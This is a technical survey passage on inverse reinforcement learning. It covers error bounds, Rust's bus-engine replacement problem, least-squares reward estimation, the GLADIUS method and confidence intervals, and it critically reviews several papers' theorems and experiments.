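*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns this idea into an algorithm for finite problems. The algorithm first cycles through the available environments until the reward estimate is reliable. It then repeatedly picks the environment whose curvature is largest relative to the curvature accumulated so far. The performance shortfall across all available environments falls like $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors. The number of environments affects only the length of the first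 phase.

In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case shortfall that plain cycling reached with 100. It often chose mazes with unreachable goals, where the expert's random moves show that all the cells she can reach have the same reward. The two-phase version caught up only after about 60 demonstrations, which suggests that the theorem's first phase is longer than necessary.

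### Exact planning and given features

The fast-rate theorem applies to the exact minimiser of the sample loss. Computing $J^*(\theta)$ and its gradient requires solving the soft planning problem with a known transition law. In a continuous space, this problem can be solved only approximately, except in special cases such as linear-quadratic control. The error bound doesn't depend on the number of states because it leaves out this computation, as Abbeel and Ng's bound did.

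Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a partial remedy based on a game between a policy player and a reward player. If both players have regret of order $\sqrt K$ over $K$ rounds, the loss of the average reward is within order $K^{-1/2}$ of the minimum. With $n$ demonstrations, reducing this optimisation error to order $1/n$ takes order $n^2$ rounds, or about a million rounds for 1,000 demonstrations. The regret bounds they cite for policy players without an inner planning loop cover finite problems and linear MDPs.

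The features are also given in advance. If they can't represent the expert's reward, the estimate still converges quickly to $\theta_\star$, but the theorem doesn't bound the distance between the reward at $\theta_\star$ and hers. The comparison with her behaviour is also uninformative if actions are continuous and she is deterministic, because the KL divergence between her trajectories and those of any soft-optimal policy is then infinite. A separate theorem covers performance in this case. If the true reward is in the class, the policy that best matches the demonstrated features, without an entropy bonus, has a performance gap of order $n^{-1/2}$. This method uses known dynamics, so it avoids the exponential growth in error that Simchowitz and colleagues found for offline imitation.

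Finally, $d$ must be finite and small compared with $n$, which excludes most neural-network rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests using a network's last hidden layer as the features and computing the Hessian only for the final layer, but leaves this to future work. The existing theorems don't cover features that change during training.

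## Estimating the policy first and solving for the reward

The fast-rate theorem requires features chosen in advance and an exact solution of the planning problem for each candidate reward. A two-step method can avoid both requirements. It first estimates the expert's action probabilities, which is behavioural cloning, and then solves the soft Bellman equation for the reward. Given $\log\pi$, this equation is linear in the value function, so the learner no longer has to solve a planning problem. But every reward compatible with the policy equals $\lambda\log\pi$ plus a shaping term, so the second step also needs a rule for choosing that term.

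### Replacing bus engines

Economists developed this method for dynamic discrete choice, and Kang traces its history. In 1987 Rust studied a manager who decides each period whether to replace a bus engine or keep maintaining it. Rust's algorithm searches over reward parameters and solves the soft Bellman equation again for each candidate. In 1993 Hotz and Miller avoided this repeated solving by computing differences in Q-values directly from ratios of choice probabilities. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that knowing the reward for one action in each state then determines all the others.

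Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain use a simplified bus problem in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*. Mileage runs from 1 to 20. Maintaining the engine costs an amount equal to the current mileage and adds 1, 2, 3 or 4 to the mileage with equal probability. Replacing it costs 5 and resets the mileage to 1. With $\gamma=0.95$ and $\lambda=1$, the soft-optimal manager replaces the engine 9% of the time at mileage 1, and 27%, 54%, 77% and 90% of the time at mileages 2 to 5.

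Suppose the learner knows the cost of replacement and the transition law. Replacement always leads to mileage 1, so $V(x)=-5-\log\pi(\text{replace}\mid x)+\gamma V(1)$. Substituting this into the compatible-reward formula removes the values altogether:

$$r(x,\text{maintain})=-5+\log\frac{\pi(\text{maintain}\mid x)}{\pi(\text{replace}\mid x)}+\gamma\,\mathbb E\Big[\log\frac{\pi(\text{replace}\mid x')}{\pi(\text{replace}\mid 1)}\Big].$$

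At mileage 1 this gives $-5+2.28+1.72=-1$, the true reward.

With real data, the learner has only counts. In a held-out sample of about 20,000 decisions, the manager replaces the engine in 804 of the 8,798 decisions at mileage 1. Putting the sample's frequencies into the formula gives a reward of $-0.96$ for maintenance at mileage 1, with a standard error of 0.07. At mileage 8, the manager replaces the engine 218 times and maintains it once. The estimated reward is about $-8.1$, close to the true $-8$, but its standard error is about 1. At mileage 9, the manager replaces the engine 73 times and never maintains it, so the estimated log-ratio and reward are both minus infinity.

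In larger problems, the learner also has to estimate the expected next value. Kang explains that Hotz and Miller's method simulates from an estimated transition law, and that the error of a standard nonparametric estimate shrinks like $N^{-c/d}$ in $d$ dimensions. In 2019 Adusumilli and Eckardt replaced the simulation with updates that use only the recorded transitions in which the agent took the known-reward action. An agent who always took that action would generally visit states in different proportions from those in the recorded transitions, so the updates can diverge, as in the two-state example of the first section.

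### When small policy errors become large reward errors

Let $e(s,a)$ be the error in $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, $a_s$ the known-reward action and $g(s)$ the resulting error in the value function. With a known transition law, the reward error for action $a$ is

$$\lambda\big(e(s,a)-e(s,a_s)\big)+\gamma\big(\mathbb E[g(s')\mid s,a_s]-\mathbb E[g(s')\mid s,a]\big).$$

As before, $g$ can be as large as $\lambda\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ if the log-probabilities are accurate to $\epsilon$, but an error in $g$ that is the same in every state cancels. In the bus problem, overestimating the replacement probability at mileage 1 by 10% shifts $V(1)$ by 1.9 but the maintenance reward there by only about 0.2.

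The error doesn't cancel if different actions lead to regions where the policy estimate is wrong in opposite directions. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$, $\lambda=1$, and the action with known reward keeps the agent in its present region. If the estimated log-probability of that action is 0.01 too high in one region and 0.01 too low in the other, the estimated values are off by $-1$ and $+1$, respectively, and the estimated reward for crossing from one region to the other is off by about 2.

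### The least-squares reward

Often the learner knows no reward at all. Belomestny and colleagues then choose the shaping term by least squares:

$$f_{\text{LS}}=\arg\min_f\;\mathbb E\Big[\big(\lambda\log\pi^E(a\mid s)+f(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[f(s')\mid s,a]\big)^2\Big].$$

The outer expectation is over the state-action pairs that the expert visits in the long run. The expression in round brackets, evaluated at $f_{\text{LS}}$, is the canonical reward $R_{\text{LS}}$. It is the residual from regressing $\lambda\log\pi^E$ on all possible shaping terms.

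For the two-state example with states A and B, the result is as follows.

| State and action | Expert's reward | Least-squares reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | −0.45 |
| A, move | 0 | −0.26 |
| B, stay | 1 | 0.36 |
| B, move | 0 | −0.83 |

The least-squares reward always averages zero over the expert's behaviour, because a constant is a shaping term and the regression removes it. Here the root-mean-square distance between this reward and the expert's own is 0.61, and even unlimited data would not reduce that distance. With the barrier in place, the least-squares reward predicts that the expert tries to move 55% of the time, which is closer to the true 50% than the shaped reward's 73%. But the least-squares criterion uses no information about the new environment.

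### From policy error to reward error

The least-squares choice has a statistical advantage. Taking the residual of a regression is an orthogonal projection, which can't make a vector longer. If the learner replaces $\pi^E$ with an estimate $\hat\pi$ and computes the projection exactly, then

$$\lVert\hat R-R_{\text{LS}}\rVert\le\lambda\,\lVert\log\hat\pi-\log\pi^E\rVert$$

in the mean-square norm under the expert's distribution. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ does not appear.

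Belomestny and colleagues estimate the policy by penalised maximum likelihood from a single trajectory of $N$ steps. Successive states depend on each other, so the theorem assumes that the trajectory forgets its starting point at a geometric rate. Its mixing time $\tau$ measures how long this takes, and the trajectory is worth roughly $N/\tau$ independent observations. The theorem also assumes that every candidate policy gives every action a probability of at least $\alpha$, and that the policy class is about as complex as one with $D$ parameters. Let $\ell=\log(1/\alpha)+2$. Leaving out constants and the effect of the starting state, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

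$$\lVert\hat R-R_{\text{LS}}\rVert^2\lesssim\lambda^2\ell\Big[\Delta+\frac{\ell\,\tau}{N}\Big(D\log\frac{N}{\alpha}+\log\frac1\delta\Big)\Big].$$

Here $\Delta$ is the minimum, over candidate policies, of the policy's average KL divergence from the expert plus the policy's penalty. If the class contains the expert's policy and there is no penalty, $\Delta$ is zero and the reward error shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors.

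The lower limit $\alpha$ keeps the logarithms finite. At $\alpha=0.0001$, the factor $\ell^2$ is about 126. A higher limit reduces this factor but may exclude the expert's policy. In the bus problem, the manager maintains an engine at mileage 10 with probability 0.0007. If every candidate policy must give maintenance a probability of at least 0.01, the estimated log-probability of maintenance at that mileage is too high by at least 2.7, and more data can't correct this error.

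$\alpha$ can also depend on the discount factor. The smallest action probability is roughly $e^{-\Gamma/\lambda}$, where $\Gamma$ is the largest gap between the Q-values of two actions in one state. If one action has lasting consequences, $\Gamma$ can be of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, and $\ell$ grows in proportion to $\Gamma$.

### Smoothness and dimension

Belomestny and colleagues then let neural networks represent the policy. They take the state space to be the unit cube in $d$ dimensions and assume that the expert's Q-function has smoothness $\beta$, which roughly means $\beta$ bounded derivatives. Let $K$ bound the size of the Q-function and its derivatives. For suitable sparse networks with rectified-linear (ReLU) units, the squared reward error is at most of order

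$$K^{\frac{2d}{d+2\beta}}\Big(\frac{\lambda^2|A|\,\tau}{N}\Big)^{\frac{2\beta}{d+2\beta}},$$

up to powers of $\log N$. The table shows what this means for three actions, a mixing time of 10 and $K=\lambda=1$. It ignores constants and logarithms, so the sample sizes are useful mainly for comparison.

| State variables | Smoothness $\beta$ | Rate of the reward error | Steps for an error of 0.1 | More data needed to halve the error |
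|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | $N^{-1/4}$ | 300,000 | 16 times |
| 2 | 2 | $N^{-1/3}$ | 30,000 | 8 times |
| 4 | 1 | $N^{-1/6}$ | 30 million | 64 times |
| 4 | 2 | $N^{-1/4}$ | 300,000 | 16 times |
| 10 | 2 | $N^{-1/7}$ | 300 million | 128 times |

The merging driver has four state variables, so smoothness makes a large difference to her problem, but it may be absent. If her reward drops suddenly when two cars touch, her Q-function jumps there too, and the theorem doesn't apply even with $\beta=1$.

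A matching lower bound shows that no estimator can improve on the networks' rate in the worst case. Suppose the shaping function is fixed in advance and the density of the next state always lies between two positive constants. Then every estimator has an expected squared error of at least order $K^{2d/(d+2\beta)}(\lambda^2|A|/N)^{2\beta/(d+2\beta)}$ for some expert whose Q-function has smoothness $\beta$. If the shaping function is zero, the target is $\lambda\log\pi^E$, so the theorem establishes how hard the policy is to estimate. It doesn't directly cover the least-squares reward, whose shaping term changes with the policy.

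### Computing the projection

The exact projection requires the transition law and the expert's long-run state distribution. Belomestny and colleagues instead use $p$ basis functions and a second, independent trajectory of $N$ steps. The least-squares equations contain products of expectations, which a single recorded transition can't estimate without bias. Their algorithm therefore tracks auxiliary quantities with large update steps and adjusts the main coefficients with smaller ones.

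The bound for the computable estimator adds up the four errors listed in the first section, with these sizes:

- The error from estimating the policy is the one above.
- The error from using only $p$ basis functions is of order $p^{-\beta/d}/(1-\gamma)$.
- Using $\hat\pi$ inside the equations adds the policy error again, multiplied by $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$ and a constant that depends on the basis.
- Stopping the updates after $N$ steps adds an error of order $N^{-1/2}$, with another constant that depends on the basis.

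At $\gamma=0.99$, the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$ is 100 million. It multiplies a constant that contains the inverse fourth power of the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix of feature averages. If the expert takes one action 1% of the time in every state, this eigenvalue is at most a hundredth of what the basis alone would give, which contributes another factor of at least 100 million. The constant also contains the sixteenth power of the largest feature norm, which is about 43 million for nine standardised sine and cosine functions. Rare actions enter the exact projection only through logarithms, but they make this bound much larger. Much of that increase probably comes from a crude proof. But since the constants change with $p$, the theorem doesn't yet establish how fast the total error shrinks when $p$ grows with the data.

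### One loss for both steps

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain keep the economists' known-reward action but carry out both steps at once. They represent the Q-function by a neural network and minimise

$$\mathbb E\Big[-\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)+\mathbf 1\{a=a_s\}\big(r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V_Q(s')\mid s,a]-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $V_Q$ is the log-sum-exp of the Q-values and $\pi_Q$ is their softmax. The expectation is over the expert's data. The first term is the cloning loss, which determines the differences between Q-values in each state. The second is the squared error in the Bellman equation for the known-reward action, which determines their level.

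The expectation inside the square has to be estimated because the data contain only sampled next states. Replacing $\mathbb E[V_Q(s')\mid s,a]$ with the value of one sampled state adds $\gamma^2\operatorname{Var}(V_Q(s')\mid s,a)$ to the expected loss, a bias that more data doesn't remove. Suppose the known-reward action leads with equal probability to states with values 0 and 10, and $\gamma=0.95$. The expected loss at the true Q-function is then 22.6 instead of zero, and the learner can lower it by making the two values more alike.

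Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain correct this by training a second function $\zeta(s,a)$ to predict $V_Q(s')$ and subtracting $\gamma^2(V_Q(s')-\zeta(s,a))^2$ from the loss. If $\zeta$ equals the conditional mean, the subtraction removes exactly the extra variance. Their algorithm, GLADIUS, alternates gradient steps on $\zeta$ and $Q$. At the end it computes the reward as $\hat r=\hat Q-\gamma\hat\zeta$, so it doesn't need to estimate the transition law.

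### What global convergence rests on

The loss isn't convex in the network's weights, so the convergence theorem uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which a small gradient implies a nearly minimal loss. For both $Q$ and $\zeta$, the proof requires the smallest eigenvalue of the network's tangent kernel at the sampled points to stay above some $\mu>0$ throughout the region where training happens. Each network therefore needs at least as many weights as there are distinct state-action pairs at which the loss evaluates it.

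The theorem also assumes that the network class contains the true Q-function and that a small loss implies a small error in $Q$. The second assumption may hold only with a very large constant if the known-reward action leads to states that are rare in the data. Under these assumptions, after $T$ gradient steps on $N$ transitions, the root-mean-square error in $Q$ is of order $N^{-1/2}$, plus an optimisation error of order $T^{-1/4}$ at best.

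Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain state the result for continuous state spaces, but the assumption about the tangent kernel undermines the method in that setting. No state-action pair occurs twice, so the data contain only one next state for each pair. A network $\zeta$ that satisfies the assumption can fit the value at each next state exactly. The correction is then zero at the best fit, which leaves the biased loss. The network for $Q$ can also push the probability of each recorded action towards one, so the loss on the sample has no finite minimiser, although the theorem assumes one exists in a bounded region. A smaller network or early stopping may avoid both problems in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover those cases. Both problems disappear if the data consist of a few states that recur many times.

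The $N^{-1/2}$ rate also can't hold with the same constant for all smooth Q-functions, because that would contradict the lower bound of Belomestny and colleagues. The constant must depend on the network class and may grow quickly as the class grows.

### Experiments that measure reward error

Most experiments in this literature measure only the learner's return. The bus problem has a known reward, so Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain could measure the error of the estimated reward directly. The table gives the average percentage error on the state-action pairs that the expert visits.

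| Trajectories of 100 decisions | GLADIUS | Rust's algorithm | Maximum likelihood | Cloning | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.44 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 80.55 | 114.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 72.17 | 112.98 |
| 5,000 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 46.45 | 119.18 |

Rust's algorithm and maximum likelihood were given the exact transition law and a maintenance cost proportional to mileage. Surprisingly, GLADIUS did better without either. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain attribute this to the concentration of the data at low mileages. But GLADIUS also has to be given the reward of one action, apparently replacement, since its estimates for that action are almost exactly $-5$. The other two methods estimated the replacement cost. With 1,000 trajectories, Rust's algorithm estimated it as 5.033 and the maintenance cost as 1.012 per unit of mileage. Rescaling both so that replacement costs 5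 reduces the error in the maintenance cost from 1.2% to 0.5%, about the same as the average error of GLADIUS on maintenance decisions. Replacement decisions, whose reward GLADIUS was given, also make up 43% of the held-out sample, which lowers GLADIUS's average error over the whole sample.

Cloning and IQ-Learn have large errors for a similar reason, since neither method used a known reward to set the level of the Q-values. Cloning followed by the bus formula above would be a fairer baseline, but the comparison doesn't include it.

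The average also gives little weight to states that the expert rarely visits. With 50 trajectories, GLADIUS estimated the reward for maintenance at mileage 10 as $-13.7$ instead of $-10$. The held-out data contained no maintenance beyond mileage 7. The two methods that were given the linear form of the reward extrapolated to about $-9.6$ and $-9.7$. If engines became more expensive, managers would maintain them for longer before replacing them, and predictions would depend on the rewards at these high mileages.

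In another test, the state also contained up to 100 random variables that affected neither the reward nor the mileage. With 1,000 trajectories, the error of GLADIUS rose from 1.24% with two such variables to 11.35% with 100. This is a good result for such a large state space, although the underlying problem is still one-dimensional. The convergence theorem doesn't explain the result, because the network with 100 extra variables has roughly 1,200 weights, far fewer than the 80,000 training decisions, nearly all in distinct states. The experiments also hardly test the correction for random transitions, since replacement always leads to mileage 1 and the true value doesn't depend on the extra variables.

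### Separate regressions and confidence intervals

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* separates the two steps. Any classifier that outputs probabilities can estimate the policy. If one action's reward is known, regressions can then solve the earlier equation that determines $V$ from that action's reward and probability. Each round computes the equation's right-hand side from the previous estimate of $V$ and fits a new function of the state to the result. Exact regressions multiply the error by $\gamma$ each round, so reducing it to 1% of its initial size takes about 90 rounds at $\gamma=0.95$ and 459 at $\gamma=0.99$. With function approximation, Kang's analysis of this kind of iteration guarantees convergence if the data contain states in the proportions that the known-reward action would produce in the long run. The limit is the true value function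 only if the regression class contains it. The bus manager usually maintains new engines, so the data don't contain states in those proportions. But replacement always leads to the same state, so only one unknown number, $V(1)$, appears on the right-hand side and the regressions cause no difficulty.

The error bounds above don't give usable confidence intervals, because their constants are unknown or very large. In a small finite problem, ordinary large-sample theory is enough to compute one. For example, the standard error of 0.07 for maintenance at mileage 1 gives a 95% interval from $-1.10$ to $-0.82$, assuming the transition law is known. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus address inference for more flexible models in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025).

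Debiased machine learning, the general technique in this area, estimates an average, such as the mean reward over a group of states, because an average can be much easier to estimate than the reward at one state. It adds a correction that cancels the leading effect of errors in the estimated policy. The remaining effect is typically a product of two estimation errors. If both errors shrink faster than $N^{-1/4}$, their product is negligible next to the sampling error of order $N^{-1/2}$, and a standard confidence interval is valid for large samples. At the rates in the earlier table, the policy estimate meets this condition with two state variables and $\beta=2$, but not with the merging driver's four state variables.
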